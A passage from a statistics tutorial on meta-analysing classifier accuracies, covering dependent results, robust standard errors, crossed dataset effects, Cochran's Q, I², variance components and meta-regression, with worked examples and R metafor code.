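| 0.80 | 0.354 | 0.093 |

All four estimates lead to the same broad conclusion, and the largest gap between them is smaller than the standard error of the first. But as the example shows, the choice between an ordinary three-level model and one with correlated errors can matter more than the exact value of ρ. Analysts should report results for a low, a medium and a high value of ρ.

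Assuming a single correlation for all pairs is crude for classifiers, because two versions of one neural network will make mostly the same errors, while a neural network and a decision tree will share fewer. `vcalc` can use different correlations for different kinds of pairs. In his version of the reoffending analysis, Viechtbauer assumed a correlation of 0.70 for the same type of offence and 0.50 for different types. A synthesis of classifiers could assume a higher correlation within a family of algorithms than between families, as long as the values stay within the limits set by the accuracies.

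### Cluster-robust standard errors

Robust variance estimation takes another approach. It doesn't need the right correlations, because it calculates the standard error from how far the studies' results actually fall from the pooled estimate. For a model without moderators, the basic formula for the variance of the pooled estimate is

Σ W_j²(ȳ_j − μ̂)² / (Σ W_j)²

Here W_j is the weight of study j, ȳ_j is its weighted average and μ̂ is the pooled estimate. Each study contributes one squared deviation. If errors within studies are strongly correlated, the study averages vary more and the squared deviations are larger. Statisticians call the general formula a sandwich estimator because the observed deviations are between two copies of the same matrix.

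The 20 paper averages in the satellite-image study have a variance of 0.0188 on the transformed scale. With equal weights and a correction for the small number of papers, the robust standard error is √(0.0188/20) = 0.031. The three-level model gave a similar standard error of 0.033.

The basic formula needs many studies because each study supplies only one deviation. Hedges, Tipton and Johnson, who introduced the method, suggested a minimum of roughly 40 studies. Later corrections adjust the standard errors and degrees of freedom for smaller collections. According to Assink and Wibbelink, these corrections can still be unreliable, and tests of several coefficients at once can have too little power. For such tests, they point to a bootstrap method that repeatedly resamples whole studies.

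An analyst can combine both remedies. The three-level model with an assumed correlation then serves as a working model, which determines the weights, and the robust formula supplies standard errors that remain valid if the assumed correlation is wrong. James Pustejovsky and Elizabeth Tipton call this working model the correlated and hierarchical effects model. In metafor, it takes one more line after the code above:

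```r
robust(res, cluster = study, clubSandwich = TRUE)
```

In the reoffending data, this step left the pooled estimates unchanged but increased their standard errors. It does not correct σ²_B or σ²_W, which still depend on the working model. When the classifiers in a synthesis share small test sets, combining an assumed correlation with robust standard errors is the most defensible default. With large test sets, the assumed correlation hardly matters, but the robust standard errors are still a useful check.

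### Three methods on the same data

Sun, Wang and Lambert (2025), in *Comparing Three Approaches to Handling Dependency*, tried the methods on a real dataset of 565 correlations between students' confidence in their writing and its quality. The correlations came from 76 studies, which contributed between 1 and 92 each.

| Method | Pooled effect size | Standard error | Variance of true effects |
|---|---|---|---|
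| Treating all results as independent | 0.263 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Averaging within studies | 0.318 | 0.030 | 0.058 |
| Three-level model | 0.313 | 0.027 | 0.014 within, 0.046 between |
| Robust variance estimation | 0.318 | 0.030 | 0.052 |

Treating the results as independent gave a standard error about a third as large as the other methods gave. It also lowered the pooled value, because studies that reported many correlations tended to report weaker ones. The other three methods nearly agreed. Sun and colleagues varied the correlation assumed in robust variance estimation from 0 to 1, and the pooled value and standard error stayed the same.

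They then repeated the comparison on six smaller datasets of 26 to 61 studies, leaving out studies with only one correlation. They conclude that averaging gives much smaller variance estimates than the other methods. In the dataset of 26 studies with at least six correlations each, for example, averaging gives 0.016, compared with 0.030 for the three-level model and 0.035 for robust variance estimation. However, the three-level figure is the sum of the between-study and within-study variances. The between-study variance alone is 0.017, and it differs from the averaging estimate by no more than 0.003 in any of the six datasets. Averaging therefore estimated the differences between studies about as well as the three-level model did, but lost the differences within studies.

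The true effect in real data is unknown, so this comparison cannot show which method is most accurate. Its effect sizes are also correlations rather than classifier accuracies. In both this comparison and the simulation by Moeyaert and colleagues, the choice among the three methods has little influence on the pooled value. The choice matters more for estimating how much classifiers differ within a paper.

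### Datasets that several papers use

When research groups test their classifiers on the same public data, their papers are no longer independent of each other, and each result belongs to a dataset as well as a paper. Of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, 74 used the same family of hotel-review datasets, 24 used transcripts of court hearings, and 21 used a third collection with reviews by customers, employees and paid writers.

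A shared dataset makes true accuracies similar across papers. The hotel data, for instance, combine genuine reviews from the travel site TripAdvisor with fake ones written by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. A classifier can score well by recognising where a review came from instead of whether it is honest. This raises accuracy in every paper that uses these data, whatever algorithms it uses.

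Results are nested if each dataset belongs to a single paper. If a paper can use several datasets and a dataset can appear in several papers, the two groupings are crossed. The model then needs a separate random effect for each:

y = μ + study effect + dataset effect + result effect + sampling error

With σ²_D for the variance of the dataset effects, the covariance of two true effect sizes depends on what the results have in common:

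| The two results share | Covariance |
|---|---|
| Study and dataset | σ²_B + σ²_D |
| Only the study | σ²_B |
| Only the dataset | σ²_D |
| Neither | 0 |

In metafor, the random effects form a list:

```r
rma.mv(yi, vi, data = dat,
       random = list(~ 1 | study, ~ 1 | dataset, ~ 1 | id))
```

The last term needs a column with a different value in every row. If result numbers restart at 1 in each paper, as in the extraction table above, `~ 1 | result` would give the first result of every paper the same random effect.

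Ignoring shared data can greatly exaggerate the amount of evidence. Loconte and colleagues estimate a variance of 0.29 between datasets and 0.55 between reports on the logit scale. If 74 reports with these variances all use one dataset, the variance of their average is 0.29 + 0.55/74 = 0.30, because averaging doesn't reduce the dataset effect. Treating the reports as independent would give (0.29 + 0.55)/74 = 0.011. The 74 reports contain about as much information on the accuracy of lie detection in general as three reports that each use a different dataset.

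Papers that share a dataset can also have correlated sampling errors, especially if they cross-validate on all of it. The `cluster` argument of `vcalc` should then identify the dataset instead of the paper. Robust standard errors are harder to apply because they need independent clusters. Papers that share a dataset are not independent, and neither are datasets that appear in the same paper. An analyst can merge all papers and datasets that are linked, directly or through others, into one cluster, but too few clusters will remain if one dataset links most of the papers.

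Language models create the same problem, because many papers test the same few models on the same public benchmarks. A synthesis of such papers needs random effects for the paper, the benchmark, the language model and the result. Imagine ten papers that each test the same five language models on the same eight benchmarks, which gives 400 accuracies. Suppose that each of the four random effects has a variance of 0.2 on the logit scale, and that sampling error is negligible. The variance of the pooled estimate is then

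0.2/10 + 0.2/8 + 0.2/5 + 0.2/400 = 0.086

The correct standard error is 0.29. A three-level model with effects only for papers and results would treat the differences between language models and between benchmarks as within-study variation, giving a variance of about 0.2/10 + 0.6/400 = 0.022 and a standard error of 0.15. Ten more papers on the same models and benchmarks would barely reduce the correct standard error, because the five language models contribute almost half of the variance.

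This calculation applies if readers want to generalise to other language models and benchmarks. If they care only about these five models, the analyst should estimate a separate average for each and leave out the random effect. Separate averages are also better when there are only two or three models, because that is too few to estimate a variance.

Crossed paper and dataset effects are hard to separate if most datasets appear in only one paper, because the two effects then coincide. The `profile` command will show a flat curve if the data are insufficient to separate them.

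### The deception-detection study's pooled accuracy

Loconte and colleagues pooled 3,653 results from 161 reports and 97 datasets. Their model has a random effect for each report and one for each dataset. It also includes the majority-class share, so that the pooled value applies to data with equal numbers of true and false statements. They estimate an average logit of 1.07 (standard error 0.08), which converts to an accuracy of 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%).

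The standard error depends mostly on the numbers of reports and datasets. With equal weights for each, it would be about √(0.29/97 + 0.55/161) = 0.08, which matches the published value. If all 3,653 results were independent and had the same total variance, it would be √(0.84/3,653) = 0.015.

The 95% interval for the between-dataset variance runs from 0.19 to 0.46. For the between-report variance, the lower limit is 0.42, but the search for an upper limit did not converge, which may mean that the two sources of variance are hard to separate with these data. The split between them also changes when the model includes features of the data and the classifiers, with the between-dataset variance rising to 2.73.

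### The missing result-level effect

The model formula in the deception-detection study has no random effect for the individual result, and the published variance shares fit this. Datasets account for 34.8% of the total variance and reports for 64.8%. Together they make up all of the 99.6% that Loconte and colleagues attribute to differences in true accuracy, which leaves none for differences between results from the same report and dataset.

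The model therefore assumes that all classifiers a report tests on one dataset have the same true accuracy, apart from differences explained by the moderators, and it treats any remaining difference as sampling error. The metafor package's documentation calls this omission "a common mistake".

In the documentation's example on school calendars, leaving out the lower-level effect changes the pooled difference from 0.185 to 0.196 and its standard error from 0.085 to 0.090. These changes are small because about two-thirds of the true variation lies between districts. Gambarota (2025), in *Multilevel and Multivariate Meta-Analysis*, notes from a course by Viechtbauer, gets the same figures as the shortened model by first combining the studies in each district into one estimate and then pooling the 11 estimates. The shortened model still treats districts as the independent units, which keeps the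 standard error of the overall average from being too small.

Including report and dataset effects in the model does not stop the standard error from being too small when classifiers are compared within a report. Loconte and colleagues compared ways of converting text into numbers for a classifier. Classifiers that used word frequencies had a higher logit accuracy than those that used linguistic features such as parts of speech, by an estimated 0.25 with a standard error of only 0.005. Many reports tested both kinds on the same data, so the report and dataset effects largely cancel. The model is left with only sampling error, which is tiny when test sets are large.

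A simplified example with 500 pairs of classifiers shows how much the missing effect could matter. Each pair comes from one report and is tested on 1,600 statements, with accuracies near 0.80. The sampling variance of each logit is 1/(1,600 × 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.0039. If the true logits within a report have variance σ²_W, the standard error of the average difference is √(2(σ²_W + 0.0039)/500).

| Assumed standard deviation of true logits within a report | Range around an accuracy of 0.80 (one standard deviation) | Standard error of the average difference |
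|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in the published model) | 0.80 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.007 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 to 0.84 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.032 |

With no scatter, the calculation gives nearly the published standard error. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is about five times larger. Even a standard deviation of 0.5 is plausible, because the within-study variance in the satellite-image study corresponds to about 0.5 at an accuracy of 0.80. Some scatter is almost inevitable, since classifiers in the same broad category differ in their algorithms, settings and training.

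The difference of 0.25 would remain clear under any of these assumptions, but smaller differences might not. Loconte and colleagues report that neural networks have an advantage of 0.03 over simpler statistical models, also with a standard error of 0.005. If the correct standard error were 0.019, this advantage would be compatible with zero.

Correlation between sampling errors, by contrast, reduces the standard error. A correlation of 0.49 would make the sampling part about 30% smaller, but this offsets little of the problem when σ²_W is much larger than the sampling variance.

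Features that are the same for every result on a dataset are affected much less, because comparisons of those features still include the dataset effect. The coefficients for most sources of data, such as online experiments, have standard errors of about 0.46, almost a hundred times as large as those for the text features.

The omission may also bias the pooled accuracy. Without a result-level effect, the model weights the results from one report and dataset by 1/v, which on the logit scale gives more weight to accuracies close to 0.5. Suppose a report gives accuracies of 0.75 and 0.95 for two classifiers tested on the same 1,600 statements. The lower accuracy receives almost four times the weight of the higher one, and the combined accuracy is 0.81. With a result-level standard deviation of 0.3, the weights are nearly equal and the combined accuracy is 0.88. Most reports will have less extreme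 differences, but the bias is downward whenever accuracies are above 0.5. The true pooled figure could therefore be somewhat higher than 74.4%, though the published estimates don't show by how much.

Adding `~ 1 | id` to the list of random effects, as in the crossed model above, fixes both problems. If the within-report scatter is negligible, its estimated variance will be close to zero and the results will hardly change.

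## Cochran's Q, I² and the split of the variance

To explain why accuracies differ, an analyst first needs to know how much of the variation is sampling error. Most meta-analyses report Cochran's Q and I² for this purpose, and a three-level model adds the between-study variance σ²_B and the within-study variance σ²_W.

### Cochran's Q

Q, named after the statistician William Cochran, adds up the squared deviations of k results from their average:

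Q = Σ w_i(y_i − ȳ)²

The weight w_i is 1/v_i, and ȳ is the common-effect average, so each term in Q is a result's squared deviation from ȳ divided by its sampling variance. If all results have the same true value, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of k − 1. The test rejects the hypothesis of a single true value if Q falls in the top 5% of that distribution.

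For example, if three papers report accuracies of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 on 100, 200 and 900 test cases, the common-effect average is 0.88. The three papers contribute 15.6, 8.2 and 3.5 to Q, which is about 27. This is well above 6.0, the 5% cut-off for two degrees of freedom, and sampling error alone would produce a Q this large about once in a million collections.

A significant Q means only that the true accuracies are not all the same. One unusual classifier among twenty equal ones can be enough to make Q significant. The test can also miss real differences, so a Q below the cut-off does not show that the accuracies are equal.

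### Power and test-set size

Suppose 20 classifiers have true accuracies that vary around 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so that most lie between 0.86 and 0.94. Each is tested on its own 100 cases, which gives a sampling variance of 0.90 × 0.10/100 = 0.0009. The variance of the true accuracies, τ², is 0.02² = 0.0004. The expected value of Q is approximately

(k − 1)(1 + τ²/v) = 19 × (1 + 0.0004/0.0009) = 27

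The 5% cut-off for 19 degrees of freedom is 30, so the test detects these differences in only about a third of such collections. With five classifiers it would detect them in 16%, and an analyst would need about 90 classifiers to reach the conventional power of 80%.

Cochran's Q test normally has low power in medical meta-analyses. JBI's *Standard chi-squared test (Cochran test)*, a page in a manual for health reviewers, describes its power as very low in most cases. *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* cites surveys of the Cochrane Library in which the median number of studies per meta-analysis was between 3 and 7.

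Machine-learning papers often have the opposite problem. If the same 20 classifiers are each tested on 10,000 cases, v falls to 0.000009 and the expected Q rises to 863. Rejection is then practically certain, although the spread of the true accuracies has not changed. With large enough test sets, even a difference of a tenth of a percentage point will be significant.

### Differences within and between papers

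Q also doesn't depend on which paper a result comes from, so shuffling the study column of the extraction table would not change it.

Suppose the 20 results come from five papers with four results each, and sampling error is negligible. If all the variation is between papers, the four classifiers in each paper have the same accuracy, and the standard error of the average is 0.02/√5 = 0.009. If all the variation is within papers, the standard error is 0.02/√20 = 0.004. Variation between papers suggests differences in datasets and tasks, whereas variation within papers suggests differences in algorithms and settings. Q can be the same in both cases, which is why Assink and Wibbelink call the overall Q test "not very informative" in a three-level analysis.

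### Estimated variances and shared test cases

Cochran's Q follows a chi-square distribution only if the sampling variances are known, but analysts usually estimate them from the results. On the raw and logit scales, sampling error therefore affects both a result's deviation from the pooled mean and its weight.

Kulinskaya, Dollinger and Bjørkestøl (2009), in *Testing for Homogeneity in Meta-Analysis*, note that the chi-square approximation to the distribution of Q has long been known to be inaccurate for moderate sample sizes. Hoaglin (2016), in *Misunderstandings about Q and 'Cochran's Q test' in meta-analysis*, adds that Cochran deliberately did not use Q itself to test for heterogeneity. Several popular estimators of the between-study variance also use the expected value of Q under this incorrect chi-square distribution. Kulinskaya and Hoaglin (2023), in *On the Q statistic with constant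 weights in meta-analysis of binary outcomes*, studied a version of Q whose weights do not depend on the observed results.

The arcsine transformations avoid most of this problem. The problem remains on the logit scale, but it shrinks as test sets grow and cannot explain a Q that is a hundred times its degrees of freedom.

Shared test cases are a more serious problem. If all 20 classifiers are tested on the same 100 cases and their sampling errors have a correlation of 0.5, half of the sampling variance shifts all the accuracies together and adds nothing to their spread. The expected Q is then 19 × (0.5 + 0.0004/0.0009) = 18, below the 19 that the chi-square distribution predicts for equally accurate classifiers, so real differences look like sampling error alone. An inflated n has the opposite effect, because it makes v too small and Q too large.

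### Q in the three syntheses

All three syntheses report values of Q far above the cut-off:

| | Satellite-image study | Twitter sentiment study | Deception-detection study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 12,000,000 | 518,042 | 468,606 |
| Degrees of freedom | 85 | 194 | 3,651 |
| 5% cut-off | 108 | 228 | 3,793 |
| Q per degree of freedom | 141,000 | 2,670 | 128 |
| True accuracies within one standard deviation of the average | 0.77 to 0.97 | 0.65 to 0.91 | 0.54 to 0.88 |

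The last row shows the published variances converted back to accuracies. For the deception-detection study, the figures show the variation that remained after Loconte and colleagues adjusted for the majority-class share, and the range applies to data with equal numbers of true and false statements.

Q per degree of freedom is by far the highest in the satellite-image study, which has the narrowest range of true accuracies, and lowest in the deception-detection study, which has the widest. This happens because the test sets differ in size. Solving the expected-Q formula for v gives typical test sets of roughly 1.3 million cases for the satellite papers, 24,000 for the Twitter papers and 800 for the deception papers. These are crude estimates, because a few very large test sets can dominate Q.

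The typical sampling variance of 10⁻⁸ that Klingwort and colleagues report implies an even larger number of cases, about 25 million, which is plausible only if many of them are pixels. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so they carry much less information than the same number of independent cases. If a test set consists of blocks of 10,000 pixels, and the errors of any two pixels in a block have a correlation of 0.1, each block carries about as much information as 10,000/(1 + 9,999 × 0.1) = 10 independent pixels. The 25 million pixels then carry only as much information as 25,000 independent cases.

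The conclusion that the satellite classifiers differ in true accuracy holds even if every n is divided by 65,536, the number of pixels in a 256 by 256 image. Q would fall from 12 million to about 183, still well above the cut-off of 108.

### I² and its critics

I² expresses heterogeneity as a share of the total variance:

I² = (Q − (k − 1))/Q, or zero if this is negative

Higgins and Thompson introduced I² in 2002 in *Quantifying heterogeneity in a meta-analysis*. They wanted a measure that did not depend on the number of studies, as the Q test does, or on the scale of the effect size, as the between-study variance does. *Measuring inconsistency in meta-analyses* then recommended I² to medical readers as a better measure of consistency between trials.

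I² solves the problem of the number of studies but not that of their size. If all results have the same sampling variance, I² estimates τ²/(τ² + v), which approaches 100% as v shrinks. The next table shows this for collections of 20 classifiers with an average accuracy of 0.90:

| Standard deviation of true accuracies | Test cases per classifier | Expected Q | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100 | 27 | 31% |
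| 0.02 | 1,000 | 103 | 82% |
| 0.02 | 10,000 | 863 | 98% |
| 0.002 | 1,000,000 | 863 | 98% |

The classifiers in the last row are practically interchangeable, with most true accuracies between 0.896 and 0.904. But their Q and I² are the same as in the row above, where the true accuracies are ten times as spread out.

In *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008) showed the effect with simulated data based on a real meta-analysis. They increased the size of each trial by a common factor and drew new results from the random-effects model. The estimated heterogeneity variance stayed the same on average, while I² rose rapidly to nearly 100%. They found a similar pattern in 157 published meta-analyses and concluded that the decision whether to pool should depend on the clinical relevance of the differences.

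The opposite mistake is to read a low I² from small studies as evidence that they agree. *Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials to inform subsequent phase III decisions* warns that an I² of 0% may just mean that the trials are imprecise. The same could be true of classifiers tested on a few dozen patients each.

Defenders of I² accept that it does not measure the size of the differences. *Basics of meta-analysis*, by Borenstein, Higgins and colleagues, one of whom co-invented I², makes this point with the example of a treatment whose average effect is 50 points. Readers want to know whether the effect varies from 40 to 60 or from 10 to 90, and they cannot work this out from an I² of 50%. Defenders still consider I² useful as a measure of inconsistency, meaning how far the observed results disagree relative to their precision. That use is fair, but it helps little with classifiers, because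 large test sets push I² close to 100% in almost every collection.

Fixed thresholds make misreading I² more likely. *Reinterpreting I2 Thresholds* criticises the common labels "low", "moderate" and "high" because their boundaries are unrelated to the subject of the meta-analysis and the categories overlap. *From Five-Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity* finds no theoretical justification for using a cut-off such as 50% to choose a model.

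Other critics want to replace or supplement I². *IQ* (2021) calls the dependence of I² on sample size a "fatal drawback" and proposes a measure based on analysis of variance. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *An alternative measure for quantifying the heterogeneity in meta-analysis*, developed a related statistic, I²_A, to supplement I². They argue that a common-effect model can be appropriate if the effects are similar, even when I² is close to 1. In the last row of the table, that model would give a standard error of 0.0001 instead of the correct 0.0004. The relative error is large, but the difference would matter to hardly anyone choosing a classifier.

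Measures from analysis of variance usually compare the variance between groups with the variance of individual observations. For classifiers, an observation is a single right or wrong answer, with a variance of 0.09 at an accuracy of 0.90. If true accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.02, its share of the variance is 0.0004/(0.0004 + 0.09), or 0.4%. This share does not depend on the size of the test sets, but it is harder to interpret than a standard deviation of two percentage points.

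### I² for each level

A three-level analysis can divide I² into a share for each level. The total variance of a result is σ²_B + σ²_W + v, but v differs from result to result, so the analyst needs a single representative value. The usual choice is the typical sampling variance:

ṽ = (k − 1)Σw_i / [(Σw_i)² − Σw_i²], with w_i = 1/v_i

The shares are then

between studies: I²_B = σ²_B/(σ²_B + σ²_W + ṽ)

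within studies: I²_W = σ²_W/(σ²_B + σ²_W + ṽ)

The remaining share of the variance, ṽ divided by the same total, comes from sampling error. In Assink and Wibbelink's data on young offenders, σ²_B is 0.188, σ²_W is 0.112, and the typical sampling variance ṽ is 0.022. Differences between studies therefore account for 58% of the total variance, differences within studies for 35% and sampling error for 7%.

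The formula for ṽ gives large test sets most of the influence. Suppose ten results come from 100 test cases each and ten from 10,000 each. On the plain arcsine scale, the average of the 20 sampling variances is 0.0013, but ṽ is only 0.00005, which corresponds to a test set of about 4,800 cases. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.02 around 0.90, the combined I² is 96%. Replacing ṽ with the average sampling variance would lower it to 47%. Calling ṽ "typical" is therefore misleading when a few teams count pixels as test cases and the others count images.

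When sampling variance is negligible, the shares depend only on the ratio of σ²_B to σ²_W, so they describe where the heterogeneity lies but not how much there is. Dividing both variances by 100 would leave the shares almost unchanged as long as ṽ remained much smaller than either.

### The Twitter sentiment study without moderators

Rohde and colleagues searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for peer-reviewed work containing the terms "machine learning classifier", "sentiment analysis" and "twitter". They chose 2022 because it was the last full year before Twitter became X.

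The 20 papers in their analysis reflect that year. Thirteen have COVID-19 or pandemics in their titles, and others deal with clothing brands or a British railway project. Most of the tweets are in English, with some in Nepali, Italian and Tamil. The classifiers range from simple statistical methods to neural networks and sort tweets into 2, 3 or 10 categories. None is a large language model, because these became widely known only after the search period. The pooled accuracy is therefore a historical benchmark and does not describe current systems.

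The model without moderators gives a pooled accuracy of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.85). Hartmann and colleagues found a similar average of 78% in an earlier and much larger meta-analysis of sentiment classifiers, which covered 1,169 results from 217 publications.

Rohde and colleagues estimate σ²_B as 0.020 and σ²_W as 0.008 on the double arcsine scale. Sampling variance is so small that it drops out of the calculation:

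I²_B = 0.020/(0.020 + 0.008) = 71%

I²_W = 0.008/(0.020 + 0.008) = 29%

The standard deviations are easier to interpret when converted to accuracies. The between-study standard deviation is √0.020 = 0.141, so papers within one standard deviation of the overall average have average accuracies from 0.68 to 0.90. The within-study standard deviation is √0.008 = 0.089, which corresponds to a range from 0.72 to 0.87 in a paper with an average of 0.80. Accuracy can therefore differ considerably between classifiers in the same paper, but it usually differs more between papers, which have their own tweets and categories.

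With these variances, the paper with 39 results has a weight of 49, compared with 42 for a paper with two results. The 39-result paper supplies a fifth of all the accuracies but only about a twentieth of the total weight. If all 195 results were independent, the confidence interval would be about 0.78 to 0.82, less than half as wide as the published one.

Rohde and colleagues cite the significant Q and the high I² as reasons to look for moderators. The two variances are a better reason, because they reflect differences of 10 or 20 percentage points in accuracy, which matter to anyone who wants to use these classifiers. Q and I² would have been almost as large if the differences had been trivial.

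### Testing each variance

The analyst can test the variance at each level separately with a likelihood-ratio test. To test σ²_W, the analyst fits the model twice, once with σ²_W estimated and once with it fixed at zero. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods, which measure how well each model fits the data. The test for σ²_B works the same way.

Analysts normally compare this statistic with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, whose 5% cut-off is 3.84. The resulting p-value is about twice as large as it should be, because a variance cannot be negative. If the true variance is zero, both its estimate and the statistic will be exactly zero in about half of all samples. Assink and Wibbelink recommend halving the p-value, which lowers the cut-off to 2.71. In their data, the statistics are 81.9 for σ²_W and 62.8 for σ²_B, so both variances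 are clearly above zero.

In metafor, the `sigma2` argument fixes a variance. With the data and the fitted model `res` from the earlier example, the code is:

```r
no_within  <- rma.mv(yi, vi, random = ~ 1 | study/result,
                     sigma2 = c(NA, 0), data = dat)
no_between <- rma.mv(yi, vi, random = ~ 1 | study/result,
                     sigma2 = c(0, NA), data = dat)

anova(res, no_within)
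anova(res, no_between)
confint(res)
```

`NA` marks a variance for the program to estimate, and the variances are listed in the order given by `study/result`. The p-values from `anova` are two-sided, so the analyst has to halve them. REML is suitable here because the models differ only in their random effects.

With millions of test cases, the test of σ²_W almost always rejects, as Q does, because it compares differences within papers only with sampling error. The test of σ²_B also accounts for the variation within papers. If papers did not differ, the average of ten results from a Twitter paper would have a variance of 0.008/10 = 0.0008. The model estimates a variance of 0.0208, 26 times as much. The test of σ²_B remains informative because larger test sets would barely change this comparison.

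Both tests can miss real variation if there are few papers or few results, so Assink and Wibbelink also mention a rule by Hunter and Schmidt, who regard heterogeneity as substantial if sampling error makes up less than 75% of the total variance. This rule is too easy to satisfy for classifiers. With 1,000 test cases and an accuracy of 0.90, a standard deviation of just over half a percentage point in true accuracy is enough to count as substantial heterogeneity.

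### Intervals for each variance

A confidence interval is more useful than a test because it also shows how large the variance could be. The last line of the code, `confint(res)`, calculates profile-likelihood intervals. Like `profile`, it refits the model at a series of fixed values of each variance. The 95% interval contains every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 (half the chi-square cut-off of 3.84) of the maximum.

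These intervals usually extend further above the estimate than below it, because large variances are harder to rule out than very small ones when there are few papers. This happens even with 97 datasets in the deception-detection study, where the estimated variance between datasets is 0.29 and the interval runs from 0.19 to 0.46.

Neither Rohde and colleagues nor Klingwort and colleagues give intervals for their variances. For the Twitter papers, the rough calculation used for the satellite papers gives a range for σ²_B of about 0.011 to 0.044. The published share of variance between papers is 71%, but if σ²_W stays at 0.008, it could be from 58% to 85%. The interval for σ²_W is much narrower, from about 0.007 to 0.010, because 195 results from 20 papers give 175 independent differences within papers.

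Ioannidis, Patsopoulos and Evangelou (2007) pointed out in *Uncertainty in heterogeneity estimates in meta-analyses* that heterogeneity estimates can be very uncertain. This applies to I² as much as to the variances, but an I² above 99% hides this uncertainty because its interval will be extremely narrow when test sets are large, even if σ²_B could be half or twice the published estimate.

### Reporting the variances

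A synthesis of classifiers should always report σ²_B and σ²_W with their intervals. Readers can calculate I² from these variances and the typical sampling variance, but they cannot recover the variances from I² alone. They need the variances to check the weights, plan a larger synthesis or calculate a prediction interval for a new study.

The variances do depend on the scale, a disadvantage that Higgins and Thompson wanted to avoid. The deception-detection study's total variance of 0.84 is on the logit scale and the Twitter study's 0.028 is on the double arcsine scale, so they cannot be compared directly. Readers can instead compare the ranges one standard deviation either side of each average, converted into accuracies. These are 0.54 to 0.88 for deception detection and 0.65 to 0.91 for tweets.

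## Explaining differences with meta-regression

The variances σ²_B and σ²_W show how much accuracies differ between and within papers, but not why. Meta-regression adds features of papers and results, called moderators, to the three-level model and estimates how much of the variation they account for.

### Moderators at two levels

With one moderator of each kind, the model is

y_ij = μ + β₁x_j + β₂z_ij + u_j + w_ij + e_ij

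Here x_j is a study-level moderator, such as publication year, and z_ij is a result-level moderator, such as the algorithm. Each coefficient is the expected change in the effect size when its moderator rises by one unit and the other stays the same. For a moderator with several categories, the analyst picks one category as the reference, and each coefficient is the expected difference in effect size between another category and the reference.

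The average μ is now the expected effect size when every moderator is zero. Loconte and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the majority-class share before fitting their model, so their μ is the average effect size for balanced data.

The random effects u_j and w_ij now contain only what the moderators leave unexplained. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) defines the explained share separately for each level:

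R²_B = 1 − σ²_B (with moderators) / σ²_B (without)

R²_W = 1 − σ²_W (with moderators) / σ²_W (without)

A study-level moderator cannot explain why two results from the same paper differ, so it mainly reduces σ²_B. A result-level moderator mainly reduces σ²_W, but it can also reduce σ²_B if some papers test better algorithms than others. *Quantitative evidence synthesis* notes that a moderator is of little use at a level where the variance is already close to zero.

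R²_B and R²_W can be negative because they compare variances from two separately fitted models, unlike R² in ordinary regression, where an extra predictor never makes the fit worse. The average of m results from one paper has a variance of σ²_B + σ²_W/m, so the estimate of σ²_B is roughly the observed variance of the paper averages minus σ²_W/m. If a moderator explains differences within papers but not between them, the estimate of σ²_W falls, less is subtracted, and the estimate of σ²_B rises. A moderator can also reveal hidden differences between papers. For example, if the papers with the hardest tweets used the best algorithms, their accuracies look similar to those of other papers until the model adjusts for the algorithm.

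### What guessing would score

Class balance is the obvious moderator to start with, because it affects accuracy even when a classifier has learned nothing. Suppose a program ignores the content of each case and assigns categories at random, in proportion to their shares s₁, s₂ and so on. It chooses category r with probability s_r, and the case belongs to that category with probability s_r, so its expected accuracy is

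p₀ = Σ s_r²

A classifier that always predicts the most common class has an accuracy equal to the majority-class share. This accuracy is never lower than p₀, because p₀ is a weighted average of the class shares and an average cannot exceed the largest value.

| Shares of the categories | Guessing in proportion (p₀) | Always choosing the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60%, 40% | 0.52 | 0.60 |
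| 90%, 10% | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Ten categories of 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

An accuracy of 0.85 would be impressive with ten equally common classes, but with a 90:10 split it is worse than the 0.90 achieved by always choosing the majority class. Klingwort and colleagues use p₀ as their benchmark. Majority-class accuracy is a stricter benchmark, though p₀ also reflects how the remaining cases are divided among the other classes.

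### Majority-class share in the satellite-image study

Klingwort and colleagues tested 14 features, including the type of sensor, the image resolution, the type of algorithm, the number of categories and the number of citations. They used forward selection, which starts without moderators and keeps adding the one that most improves the model until no addition helps. They judged improvement by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the number of estimated parameters minus twice the log-likelihood. Lower values are better, so a new moderator has to improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for its extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) works the same way but has a larger penalty per parameter in all but tiny datasets.

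Both criteria selected only the majority-class share. Its coefficient is 0.4335 (SE 0.0833) on the double arcsine scale. Adding it reduced σ²_B from 0.0173 to 0.0068, so it explains 61% of the between-study variance. The between-study part of I² fell much less, from 64% to 43%, because the total variance shrank too.

The majority-class share also explains 8% of the within-study variance, which is surprising for a study-level feature. The within-study and between-study variances are estimated jointly, so one can shift slightly when the other changes. The share may also have differed between results in some papers, for instance because a team used several datasets.

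The intercept is 0.9796, so the expected effect size at a share of 0.50 is 0.9796 + 0.4335 × 0.50 = 1.196, and sin²(1.196) gives an accuracy of 0.87. The same calculation for other shares gives:

| Majority-class share | Predicted accuracy | Always choosing the majority | Share of the majority rule's errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 73% |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 71% |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 60% |
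| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 36% |

The highest accuracies therefore come from the datasets where classifiers improve least on always choosing the majority class. When that class's share is above about 0.97, the predicted accuracy is lower than that of always choosing it, and the shares in this collection go up to 0.995. A deforestation map could have an accuracy of 0.97 and still miss most of the cleared patches, a danger that Klingwort and colleagues warn policymakers about.

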